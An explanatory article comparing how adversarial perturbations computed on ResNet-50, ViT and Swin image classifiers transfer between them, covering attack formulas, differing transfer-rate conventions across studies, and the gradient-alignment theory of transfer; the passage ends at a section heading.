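# Transfer of adversarial perturbations between convolutional, ViT and Swin Transformer image classifiers

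## The three kinds of classifier and how a transferred perturbation is made

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark, the list has 1,000 labels, and models usually take pictures of 224×224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change to the picture, computed to make the classifier give the wrong label. Computing it normally requires access to one classifier's internals, because the method uses that model's gradients. The altered picture sometimes also fools another classifier whose internals the attacker never had access to. Researchers call this transfer, and how often it happens depends on the two models.

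Much recent work compares convolutional networks, plain vision transformers (ViT) and Swin Transformers. These three families differ mainly in how they combine information from different parts of an image, which is easiest to follow in one model from each.

### From pixels to a label

A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image and outputs, at each position, the weighted sum of the values under the grid. The weights are the same everywhere, so when an object moves, the response moves with it. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet-50, which is built from such layers. The first layer moves 7×7 grids two pixels at a time, which shrinks the 224×224 image to a 112×112 map. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood and shrinks the map to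 56×56. Sixteen blocks follow, in four stages. Each block applies three convolutions and adds its input to the result through a "shortcut connection", which makes a network this deep trainable. From stage to stage the map shrinks from 56×56 to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7, while the number of values at each position grows from 256 to 2,048. The network then averages each of these values over the 49 remaining positions, and a linear layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class probabilities.

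ViT-B/16 has almost none of this. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. A learned linear map turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, called a token. The model adds a learned position vector to each of these tokens, because nothing else records where the patch came from. It also adds one extra token, the class token, to the sequence.

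Twelve identical layers then process the 197 tokens. In each layer, self-attention compares every token with every other, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and replaces each token's content with a weighted mix of all the tokens. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. Information from the bottom right corner of the image can therefore reach a patch in the top left corner in the first layer, whereas in ResNet-50 that takes many convolutions. The patch grid stays the same size throughout, and the label comes from the final state of the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the model uses the image's two-dimensional layout almost only when cutting the image into patches, so it has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

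Swin-B is intermediate between the two. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) computes attention on a finer grid, starting from patches of 4×4 pixels, which gives 56×56 = 3,136 tokens. Comparing every token with every other would take about 9.8 million comparisons per layer. Swin divides the map into windows of 7×7 tokens and computes attention only inside each window, which cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 64. This alone would prevent tokens in different windows from exchanging information, so every second block shifts the window grid by three tokens along each axis, and the new windows cross the old borders.

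Patch merging between stages joins the vectors of each 2×2 group of neighbouring tokens and maps them linearly to one vector twice as long as each original. Three merges give maps of 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7, the same sizes as in ResNet-50. Eighteen of Swin-B's 24 blocks work at 14×14, which is also ViT-B/16's grid size. At 7×7, a single window covers the whole map. The model predicts the label without a class token, by averaging over positions and applying a linear layer, as ResNet-50 does.

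Swin-T, the tiny version, has narrower layers than Swin-B and only six blocks in its third stage. It has 29 million parameters and Swin-B has 88 million, so a rate measured on Swin-T can't be assumed to hold for Swin-B. Two experiments on Swin-B may well have used different models too, because the name doesn't specify the weights. At 224×224, Swin-B reaches 83.5% accuracy when trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images and 85.2% when first trained on a set of 14.2 million.

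Anyone who compares ResNet-50 with Swin-B changes the layout, the training recipe and the use of attention all at once. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, pulled these apart by rebuilding ResNet-50 step by step in the image of Swin-T while leaving attention out. The newer training recipe alone raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then

- changed the number of blocks per stage from (3, 4, 6, 3) to (3, 3, 9, 3), close to Swin-T's proportions;
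- replaced the first layers with a 4×4 convolution that moves four pixels at a time, which amounts to cutting patches;
- made the main convolutions depthwise, so that each filter works on a single channel, and enlarged them to 7×7, the size of a Swin window;
- swapped the usual activation function, ReLU, for the smoother GELU, and removed most of the activation and normalisation layers.

By that point accuracy had reached 81.4%, compared with 81.3% for Swin-T. The finished family, ConvNeXt, is a convolutional network with a Swin-like layout, so transfer experiments can use it to vary attention while keeping much else fixed.

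### The budget and the sign step

Write $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its correct label and $J(x,y)$ for the model's loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to $y$. The attacker looks for an image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} J(x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The maximum norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any single colour value, and the budget $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change. Common budgets are 8/255 and 16/255, or 8 and 16 steps on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 150,528 values of a 224×224 image can change by the full amount at once. This kind of attack is untargeted, because any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for one particular wrong label.

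The simplest solution takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_x J$ is the input gradient, the direction in pixel space in which the loss rises fastest, and "sign" keeps only whether each of its entries is positive or negative. A small change $\eta$ raises the loss by roughly $\eta\cdot\nabla_x J$. If the budget limits each entry of $\eta$ to at most $\epsilon$ in size, the rise is largest when every entry has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as the matching gradient entry. The loss then rises by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With 150,528 entries, tiny contributions can add up to a large change in the output.

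The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. Iterated FGSM (I-FGSM) therefore takes $T$ short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, the index $t$ counts the steps, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. Implementations also keep every value within the legal range for an image. If $\alpha=\epsilon/T$, the $T$ steps together can't exceed the budget, so $\Pi_\epsilon$ changes nothing. Longer steps can exceed it. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 under a budget of 16/255, so without $\Pi_\epsilon$ a value that moved the same way at every step would end up 20/255 from the original.

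Projected gradient descent (PGD), which the literature credits to Madry and colleagues, uses the same update (*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, 2025) but adds a random start. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) gives the starting point as $x_0=x+U(-\epsilon,+\epsilon)$, where $U$ draws a separate uniform random number for each value. Under the maximum norm, projection and clipping are the same operation, so the random start is the only real difference between the two methods, although the 2020 paper also lists projection in place of clipping.

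Iteration has a price. As Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, observed, I-FGSM fools the model it runs on more reliably than FGSM does and fools other models less often. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

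The total $g$ starts at zero, and the decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of it is kept at each step. Dividing each step's gradient by the sum of its absolute entries puts the gradients on the same scale, since their raw sizes vary considerably between steps. With $\mu=1$, every earlier gradient counts as much as the current one. Setting $\mu=0$ removes the earlier gradients and gives I-FGSM again. Momentum smooths the update direction, which helps transfer.

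MI-FGSM has become the usual baseline. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the default backbone for most of the other attack types in its benchmark of more than a hundred methods. The paper uses settings it describes as common practice, with a maximum perturbation of 16/255, ten steps of 1.6/255, and 1,000 images at 224×224.

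### Surrogate and target

In a transfer attack, the gradients in these formulas come only from a surrogate, a model that the attacker has full access to. The attacker then gives the perturbed image to the target model. Under the usual rules, which Jiang and Chen state, the attacker has no access to the target's parameters or gradients and is not allowed to send it test queries.

Early work on transfer, from 2013 to 2016, predates all the transformers above. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported both adversarial examples and their transfer. They trained small networks on separate halves of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and perturbed test images until one network got all of them wrong. A network of the same design, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9% of these images, against 2.4% under random noise of about the same strength.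 Amplifying the perturbations raised the error to 43%, against 2.7% for equally strong noise. Goodfellow and colleagues followed in 2014 with FGSM and a first explanation of transfer, based on how nearly linear the networks are. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed that examples also transfer between quite different kinds of learning system, such as logistic regression and decision trees. Using 800 queries to each of two classifiers, hosted by Amazon and Google, they trained substitute models and used them to make adversarial examples, which the classifiers misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. Later that year Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran the first extensive study on ImageNet, with five convolutional networks. They found that untargeted examples transfer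 easily, while targeted ones almost never make another network predict the intended label. Their perturbations were large by current standards, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness steps, whereas a budget of 16/255 allows at most 16.

### What a transfer rate counts

The transfer rate is the percentage of perturbed images that the target misclassifies. In the notation of Wang and colleagues,

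$$\text{rate}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal A}\mathbb 1\big(f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the target, $\mathcal A$ is the set of perturbed images and $\mathbb 1$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The formula leaves open which images belong in $\mathcal A$, and researchers have made three different choices: all images, only those the target classifies correctly before the attack, or only those that both surrogate and target classify correctly.

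An attack's success rate depends on whether it counts images the target already misclassified. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 images and the target misclassifies 400 of them, a rate of 40% over all images. If the target's clean error is 15%, it had 150 of the images wrong before the attack. Assuming those 150 stay wrong, the attack caused 250 new errors among the 850 images the target had right, a rate of (40 − 15)/85, or about 29%. An attack that changes no predictions would score 15% over all images and 0% over the images the target had right. In general, with clean error $c$ and an all-images rate $r$, the rate among images the target got right is $(r-c)/(1-c)$, as long as the images that were wrong stay wrong.

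No such formula gives the rate on the third basis, which depends on which images the surrogate classifies correctly and could be above or below 29%. Liu and colleagues used a strict version of this basis in their 2016 study. They drew 100 images that all five of their networks classified correctly, reasoning that testing transfer means little between models that cannot classify the original image. The drawback is that the image set depends on the pool of models, so adding a weak model removes the hard images for every pair.

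Whether the transfer rate is computed over all images or only those the target classifies correctly also changes the measured difference between two attacks. Jiang and Chen tested a common addition to MI-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient is computed. The surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, meaning it was trained on perturbed images so that small changes alter its output less. With ConvNeXt-B as the target, the addition lowered the transfer rate by 16.2 percentage points over all images and by 18.97 points over the images ConvNeXt-B classifies correctly. The ratio of the two figures is 0.85, about what one would expect from a target with a clean error near 15%, because images that are wrong under both attacks add nothing to the difference but still count in the total.

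Other conventions can mislead readers who compare tables across papers. Liu and colleagues reported the target's remaining accuracy, so a low number there means strong transfer. Papernot and colleagues' formal definition counts the images on which the target's prediction changes, regardless of the correct label. In the worked example, if the target's predictions stay the same on the 150 images it already misclassified, that count is 250 in 1,000, or 25%, for an attack that scores 40% or 29% under the earlier conventions.

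## Measured transfer rates in each direction

In four recent studies, plain attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fool other convolutional networks most often, Swin less often and ViT least often. The rates differ between studies, and with MI-FGSM the rate for ViT ranges from under 7% to almost 35%. Much of that spread comes from the choice of images and would remain even if the perturbations transferred equally well in all four studies.

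### Attacks from ResNet-50

The benchmark of Wang and colleagues covers the most attacks. They sort them into six classes, depending on whether an attack changes the gradient computation, the input image, the loss or the surrogate, combines several surrogates, or trains a generator to produce perturbations. They test the attacks on the same thirteen classifiers: four convolutional networks (including ResNet-50, the usual surrogate), four transformers and five defences. The 1,000 images come from a set used in many earlier attack papers and are shrunk from 299×299 to 224×224 pixels. The rate includes every image, even those the target misclassified before the attack. Under these shared conditions, several newer gradient-based attacks do no better than one from 2021. The paper calls its transformers "ViT" and "Swin" without giving sizes, so its Swin rates can't be assumed to apply to Swin-B.

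The other three studies ran plain attacks as baselines. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, tried to improve transfer by treating the coarse and fine parts of the gradient separately. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, shuffled values inside the surrogate's feature maps. Jiang and Chen studied random resizing. In the table, the surrogate is always a normally trained ResNet-50, and the rate is the share of counted images that the target misclassifies.

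| Study | Attack | Budget | Steps | Images counted | ViT | Swin | A convolutional target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | FGSM | 16/255 | 1 | all 1,000 | 11.9% | 19.4% | 54.6% (VGG-16) |
| Wang and colleagues | I-FGSM | 16/255 | 10 of 1.6/255 | all 1,000 | 7.5% | 15.7% | 36.5% (VGG-16) |
| Wang and colleagues | MI-FGSM | 16/255 | 10 of 1.6/255 | all 1,000 | 14.5% | 28.1% | 57.9% (VGG-16) |
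| Wang, Gao and Xu | MI-FGSM | 16/255 | 10 of 2/255 | 5,000 that ResNet-50 classifies correctly | 29.3% (ViT-B/16) | 45.7% (Swin-T) | 85.2% (DenseNet-121) |
| Jiang and Chen | MI-FGSM | 16/255 | 10 of 2/255 | all 1,000 | 34.9% (ViT-B/16) | 40.9% (Swin-B) | 51.9% (InceptionV3) |
| Wu and Luo | I-FGSM | 8/255 | 50 of 2/255 | 5,000 "correctly classified" | 4.4% (ViT-B) | 5.0% (Swin-B) | 49.4% (DenseNet-121) |
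| Wu and Luo | MI-FGSM | 8/255 | 50 of 2/255 | 5,000 "correctly classified" | 6.8% (ViT-B) | 7.9% (Swin-B) | 58.6% (DenseNet-121) |

The trade-off that Dong and colleagues found between convolutional networks also appears when the targets are transformers. In the benchmark, I-FGSM fools ResNet-50, the surrogate, on 99.6% of images and ViT on 7.5%. Single-step FGSM fools ResNet-50 on only 49.2% but does better than I-FGSM on both ViT and Swin. Adding momentum to I-FGSM nearly doubles its rates on the two transformers without lowering its rate on the surrogate. The strongest attack in the benchmark, which averages gradients over many altered versions of the image and the surrogate, transfers far better than these plain attacks, reaching 90.6% on ViT and 96.3% on Swin from the same ResNet-50.

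ViT is the hardest target among the benchmark's transformers. PiT and Visformer, which build some of a convolutional network's structure into a transformer, misclassify 22.5% and 26.2% of the MI-FGSM images, close to Swin's 28.1%. MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches as ViT does but uses neither attention nor ordinary convolutions, is also hard to fool with perturbations computed on ResNet-50. Its rate is 37.2% in *Season*, between ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, and 11.6% in Wu and Luo's experiment, slightly above both transformers. Convolutional targets vary in difficulty, with MI-FGSM rates from 29.3% to 58.6% in Wu and Luo's experiment.

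Targeted attacks hardly transfer in this setting. In Jiang and Chen's tests, plain MI-FGSM perturbations crafted on ResNet-50 to produce a randomly chosen wrong label succeeded on 0.2% of images against Swin-B and 0.6% against InceptionV3.

### Why the same attack scores 14.5% and 34.9%

The gap between 14.5% and 34.9% on ViT is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is two or three percentage points with 1,000 images in each study. Both studies used MI-FGSM with ten steps and a budget of 16/255, and calculated their rates over all images.

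Their images, however, differ greatly in difficulty. Jiang and Chen drew theirs from ImageNet's validation set. Before any attack, ViT-B/16 correctly classified 404 of a pool of 500 such images and Swin-B 409, giving clean error rates of 19.2% and 18.2%. More than half of the 34.9% would therefore remain even if the attack had no effect. The benchmark's images are much easier. I-FGSM's total rate on ViT is 7.5%, and since an attack seldom corrects a wrong prediction, ViT's clean error on these images can hardly be higher than that. By the same reasoning, Swin's clean error is at most about 8.4%, the lowest rate for any attack on it in the benchmark.

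The next table uses the formula from the previous section, $(r-c)/(1-c)$, to adjust for clean error in the rates on the three targets listed under the same names in both studies. The benchmark's adjusted rates are ranges because only an upper limit on the clean error is known.

| Target | Jiang and Chen, all images | Adjusted | Wang and colleagues, all images | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 34.9% | 19.4% | 14.5% | 7.6–14.5% |
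| Swin | 40.9% | 27.8% | 28.1% | 21.5–28.1% |
| InceptionV3 | 51.9% | 36.7% | 37.4% | 23.9–37.4% |

Jiang and Chen's data provide a check on the formula. Averaged over four targets, their measured transfer rate is 44.0% over all images and 31.2% over the images each target classifies correctly. The formula predicts 30.7% for the second rate.

So clean error could explain the whole disagreement on Swin and InceptionV3. On ViT, adjusting for it reduces the gap from 20 points to between 5 and 12, and the remaining gap needs another explanation.

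Step size may explain some of the difference. With the benchmark's steps of 1.6/255, a colour value reaches the limit of 16/255 only if it moves in the same direction in all ten steps, and a single reversal leaves it at 12.8/255. With Jiang and Chen's steps of 2/255, a value can reverse once and still end at the limit. Larger steps therefore tend to use more of the budget, which should help transfer. Neither study varied step size alone, so how much it helped is unknown.

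The surrogate's weights are another possible explanation. Torchvision, a widely used image model library, offers both older and newer weights for ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer ones, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are somewhat more robust, but that doesn't establish which weights they used to measure their own rates. ResNet-50 correctly classified 80.8% of the 500 images in Jiang and Chen's pool. The original training recipe gives about 76%, so they probably used newer weights.

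Jiang and Chen also ran nominally the same attack, MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 to Swin-B, in two open-source libraries. It scored 40.9% in torchattacks and 23.9% in TransferAttack. They note that the libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preprocessing. The relative difference is larger when clean errors are excluded. If Swin-B's clean error is about 18%, then of the images it classified correctly before the attack, the torchattacks version fooled it on 28% and the TransferAttack version on only about 7%.

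Default settings can't fully explain the low rates on Swin-B, because Jiang and Chen used TransferAttack, the same library that Wang and colleagues built for their benchmark. Jiang and Chen ran ten attacks from the standard ResNet-50, and without added random resizing all ten scored between 21.8% and 25.6% on Swin-B, barely above the clean error. In the benchmark, the same ten attacks score from 28.1% to 84.7% on Swin. One of them, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before each gradient computation, scores 25.5% in Jiang and Chen's runs and 84.7% in the benchmark. A different size of Swin is unlikely to account for that gap. The weights or the image preparation seem more likely causes, and until someone identifies the cause, Jiang and Chen's low rates are poor evidence about Swin-B.

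*Season* reports higher transfer rates than the benchmark on both transformers and convolutional networks. MobileNet-V2 misclassifies 76.7% of the MI-FGSM images in *Season* and 53.4% in the benchmark, so the cause of the gap isn't specific to attention. Wang, Gao and Xu chose images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly, which removes some of the hard images but keeps those that only the target model gets wrong. They also used steps of 2/255. These two differences probably don't explain all of the 23-point gap on MobileNet-V2, so the two studies may well have used different model weights.

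The very low rates in Wu and Luo's study have at least two clear causes. First, its perturbation budget is half that of the other studies. *Season* reports that halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the average MI-FGSM rate across eight targets from 65.8% to 51.0%, with ResNet-50 as the source. Second, the study's image selection evidently removed most of the images that the transformers get wrong. I-FGSM scores under 5% on both ViT-B and Swin-B, so these models must have classified at least 95% of the clean images correctly, compared with a little over 80% in Jiang and Chen's pool. Wu and Luo's paper describes the images as correctly classified but doesn't name the model that classified them.

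Two other differences probably lowered the rates. Steps of 2/255 can reach the 8/255 limit after four steps, so most of the 50 steps only fit the perturbation more closely to ResNet-50. Wu and Luo also followed each target's official preprocessing, which would have blurred the perturbation slightly if it included resizing or cropping the finished adversarial images. Their MI-FGSM images fool ResNet-152, a deeper version of the surrogate, only 31.6% of the time, whereas those in *Season* fool the similar ResNet-101 90.4% of the time. Halving the perturbation limit doesn't normally lower the rate by 59 points, so these two differences may matter more than they seem to.

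File formats are a smaller concern. Wang and colleagues criticise studies that test adversarial images as floating-point numbers, because real image files store brightness in whole steps. Rounding to the nearest step changes a value by at most half a step, which is small compared with a perturbation budget of 16 steps. JPEG compression changes values more and could matter.

### The 40% on an adversarially trained target

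The misclassification rate of the benchmark's adversarially trained model varies little with the attack. Across all the gradient-based attacks from ResNet-50, it stays between 39.7% and 49.7%, while ViT's ranges from 7.5% to 68.4%. The adversarially trained model should be hard to fool, but it misclassifies 40.0% of the images under FGSM, 39.7% under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM. Taken at face value, these rates make it more vulnerable than ViT or Swin.

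The likely explanation is that the model gets nearly 40% of these images wrong without any attack. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In Jiang and Chen's tests, a widely used adversarially trained ResNet-50, released by Engstrom and colleagues, classified 325 of 500 clean images correctly, an error rate of 35%. MI-FGSM examples generated on a standard ResNet-50 had a 37.4% success rate against it. For a model with lighter adversarial training, the clean error rate was 29.4% and the attack success rate was 34.0%. The attack therefore seems to have added 2.4 and 4.6 points, and even these differences could be sampling error if the clean and attack measurements used different images.

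Jiang and Chen avoided the problem on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, by counting only images that both models classify correctly. Four standard surrogates fooled an adversarially trained target on 1.7% to 2.9% of these images.

Targeted attacks also help distinguish transfer from ordinary errors, since a model's mistake on a clean image rarely matches the label the attacker wanted. One attack in the benchmark, which learns which image transformations to combine, makes Swin predict the chosen label on 84.3% of images. It does the same to the adversarially trained model on 0.2% of images, although its untargeted success rate on that model is 48.6%.

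So most of the 40% is very likely clean error, although Wang and colleagues don't report the model's clean accuracy. The lowest rate for any of their untargeted attacks on the model is 38.4%. If its clean error is roughly that, plain MI-FGSM fools it on under 4% of the images it had classified correctly. The model is not immune, though, since an attack that first fine-tunes the surrogate reaches 70.8%, which is more than any plausible clean error can explain.

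### Attacks from ViT and Swin

Researchers have measured the opposite directions much less often. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) noted that a few studies had looked beyond convolutional networks but that transfer between other new architectures remained underexplored. Most tables still use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and when they use a ViT instead, the attack is usually designed for transformers.

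Nine such attacks in the benchmark use a standard ViT as the surrogate, and thirteen modify a standard ResNet-50 or its gradients in comparable ways. The median rates for the two groups roughly indicate how well perturbations transfer in each direction.

| Surrogate | Attacks | On ResNet-50 | On VGG-16 | On ViT | On Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13 | – | 85.3% | 26.1% | 47.4% |
| ViT | 9 | 51.6% | 79.7% | – | 71.0% |

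Transfer from ViT to ResNet-50 is about twice as frequent as transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT. Clean error can't fully explain the difference. The lowest rate on ResNet-50 among the nine attacks is 24.6%, and even if all of that were clean error, the adjusted median would be about 36%, well above the 26.1% in the opposite direction.

The two rows contain different attacks, so the difference may come from the methods rather than the models. Two of the simpler methods are roughly comparable because both modify the source model's gradient. One lets more of ResNet-50's gradient flow through its shortcut connections. The other blocks the part of ViT's gradient that passes through the attention weights, and also perturbs only some of the patches at each step. The ResNet-50 attack scores 18.9% on ViT, while the ViT attack scores 47.3% on ResNet-50. The choice of method probably doesn't fully explain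 a gap this wide, though this comparison can't rule that out.

Attacks made on ViT also fool Swin more often than attacks made on ResNet-50 do, with medians of 71.0% and 47.4%. The ViT attacks fool VGG-16 even more often than they fool Swin, although VGG-16 has no attention, so a target's weakness can apparently matter more than its similarity to the source model.

One of the nine attacks does not fit the pattern. It targets ViT's attention and the vectors ViT computes from image patches, and it fools ViT on 99.9% of images and VGG-16 on 87.0%. Its rate on Swin is 8.4%, which is probably no higher than Swin's error rate on clean images.

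Which target is easier to fool can depend on how the surrogate was trained. In Jiang and Chen's experiments, perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 fool Swin-B more often than ViT-B/16, but perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fool ViT-B/16 more often (82.3%, against 68.6% for Swin-B). The claim that ViT resists transfer better than Swin therefore holds only for particular surrogates.

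Swin is the least studied of the three as a surrogate. Jiang and Chen computed perturbations on Swin-B and tested them on InceptionV3, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, but they report only how much the transfer rate changed when they added random resizing to MI-FGSM. The rate rose by 23.3 percentage points on images that both the surrogate and the target classify correctly. None of the other four standard surrogates in that test gained as much; ViT-B/16 gained 13.2 points. The plain attack evidently makes poor use of Swin-B's gradients, so a low transfer rate with that attack would be weak evidence of how far Swin-B's perturbations could transfer. Comparing transfer from Swin-B to ViT-B/16 with transfer in the reverse direction could therefore mislead if it relied on plain attacks alone.

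### Rates on other images

All the rates for ViT and Swin above come from ImageNet, and there is little reason to expect them to hold on other datasets. Rates between convolutional networks also differ from one dataset to another. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Jiang and Chen's MI-FGSM images from ResNet-50 fooled a wide residual network on 92.7% of the images that both models classified correctly, and those from VGG-16 fooled it on 75.3%. On ImageNet, with twice the budget, their images from ResNet-50 fooled InceptionV3 on only about 37% of the images that InceptionV3 classified correctly. The models, image sizes and numbers of classes also differ, so it isn't clear which of these matters most.

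## Why a perturbation computed on one model can fool another

A perturbation computed on the surrogate alone can fool the target only if both models react to some of the same changes in pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues explained early on that such perturbations align with the models' weights. They tested this explanation on small images, and Liu and colleagues later showed that it fails for networks trained on ImageNet, as Klause and Bunzel (2025) note in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. Researchers have since worked out how closely two models must agree, but they still dispute what causes the agreement.

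### How far the target's loss rises

Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the input gradients of the surrogate and the target at the clean image (here $t$ stands for the target, not for a step). For a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss changes by about $g_t\cdot\delta$, which is each gradient entry times the change to that colour value, added up. FGSM sets $\delta=\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_s)$, so

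$$J_t(x+\delta)-J_t(x)\approx\epsilon\,\big(g_t\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_s)\big).$$

An attacker with access to the target would use the signs of $g_t$ instead and get the largest first-order rise, $\epsilon\|g_t\|_1$, where $\|g_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $g_t$. The transferred perturbation achieves a fraction of this maximum:

$$A=\frac{g_t\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_s)}{\|g_t\|_1}.$$

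Suppose an image has only three colour values, and the surrogate's and target's gradients are $g_s=(3,1,-2)$ and $g_t=(1,-1,-2)$. The signs of $g_s$ are $(1,1,-1)$, so the target's loss rises by $(1-1+2)\epsilon=2\epsilon$. The largest possible rise is $(1+1+2)\epsilon=4\epsilon$, which makes $A$ one half. The change to the second value lowers the target's loss, but by less than the change to the third raises it. The sizes of the surrogate's entries don't affect $A$, so $g_s=(300,\,0.01,\,-2)$ would give the same result. In general, $A=2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of the target's total absolute gradient on which the signs agree, here three quarters.

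To first order, a transferred perturbation with budget $\epsilon$ therefore has the same effect on the target as a direct attack with budget $A\epsilon$. Suppose a direct attack needs a budget of only 0.5/255 to change the target's label on some image. A transferred perturbation of 16/255 would then need an $A$ of about 0.03, which means agreement on 51.5% of the gradient instead of the 50% expected by chance. With 150,528 colour values, chance alone would typically move $A$ only about 0.003 from zero. A slight but systematic agreement can thus be enough to change the label, while random noise of the same size has almost no effect.

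A perturbation can raise the target's loss without changing its predicted label. The correct label remains the prediction as long as its probability is above one half, which corresponds to a loss below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, the loss must rise by at least 0.18 before the prediction can change, and at a probability of 0.99 it must rise by at least 0.68. This required rise is the image's margin. Images that every model in a study classifies correctly probably have wide margins on average, so a study that counts only those images should find lower transfer rates.

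The calculation also assumes that the target's gradient stays roughly the same between the clean and the perturbed image. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of Euclidean distance, so that a small $\beta$ means a smooth loss. Calculus then limits the error of the first-order estimate:

$$\big|J_t(x+\delta)-J_t(x)-g_t\cdot\delta\big|\le\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,n\epsilon^2 .$$

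The last step holds when all $n$ colour values change by the full $\epsilon$. For a 224×224 image with values between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is about $18.5\beta$ at a budget of 4/255 and $296\beta$ at 16/255. The gradients at the clean image largely determine the outcome when the target's loss is smooth. If the loss is jagged, it can fall short of the increase those gradients predict, or it can rise even though the two models' gradients disagree.

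Iterated attacks repeat the calculation at every step. The target model's loss rises by roughly the step size times the sum of $g_t\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_s)$ over all steps, where $g_t$ and $g_s$ are the target and source models' loss gradients at the current image. How well the two gradients align at the clean image describes only the first step.

### Gradient size, alignment and smoothness

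Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, carried out the same kind of derivation for several ways of limiting the perturbation. When the limit applies to Euclidean length, the target's loss rises by about

$$\epsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the target's gradient sets how vulnerable the target is to any attack, whatever the surrogate. The cosine measures alignment and depends on the pair.

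They add a third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss. They measure it by retraining the surrogate on fresh samples of the same kind of data and recording how much its loss at a given image varies. If the loss changes a lot between training runs, an attack may find a maximum that exists only in that particular surrogate. Simpler models have losses that vary less, so they tend to make better surrogates. Simpler models also tend to have smaller gradients, which makes them harder targets.

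Demontis and colleagues experimented on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with models such as support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. For the digits, they trained the target and surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated this ten times. Within each type of model, the simpler version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack. These models are very different from ViT or Swin. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing gradient size or loss variability between different learning algorithms, which presumably includes comparing a convolutional network with a transformer.

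Alignment alone can't easily explain why attacks from ViT fool ResNet-50 about twice as often as attacks from ResNet-50 fool ViT, because the angle between two gradients is the same in both directions. The fraction $A$ is not quite symmetric. Swapping the models in the three-value example gives a rise of $4\epsilon$ out of a possible $6\epsilon$. But a consistent twofold difference suggests other causes. ResNet-50 may have narrower margins or larger gradients relative to them, or ViT may have the steadier loss. The attacks used in the two directions also differed.

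*TRS* (2021) proves lower and upper bounds on transfer that depend on both gradient similarity and model smoothness. Transfer between two smooth models is guaranteed to be low if their gradients are perpendicular. Without smoothness, perpendicular gradients don't guarantee low transfer, because two decision boundaries can lie arbitrarily close together and still be perpendicular almost everywhere. For example, the boundaries could be two fine zigzags along the same straight line, one rising at 45 degrees wherever the other falls at 45 degrees. They are perpendicular at nearly every point, yet any perturbation that goes well past the line crosses both.

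### Features that different models share

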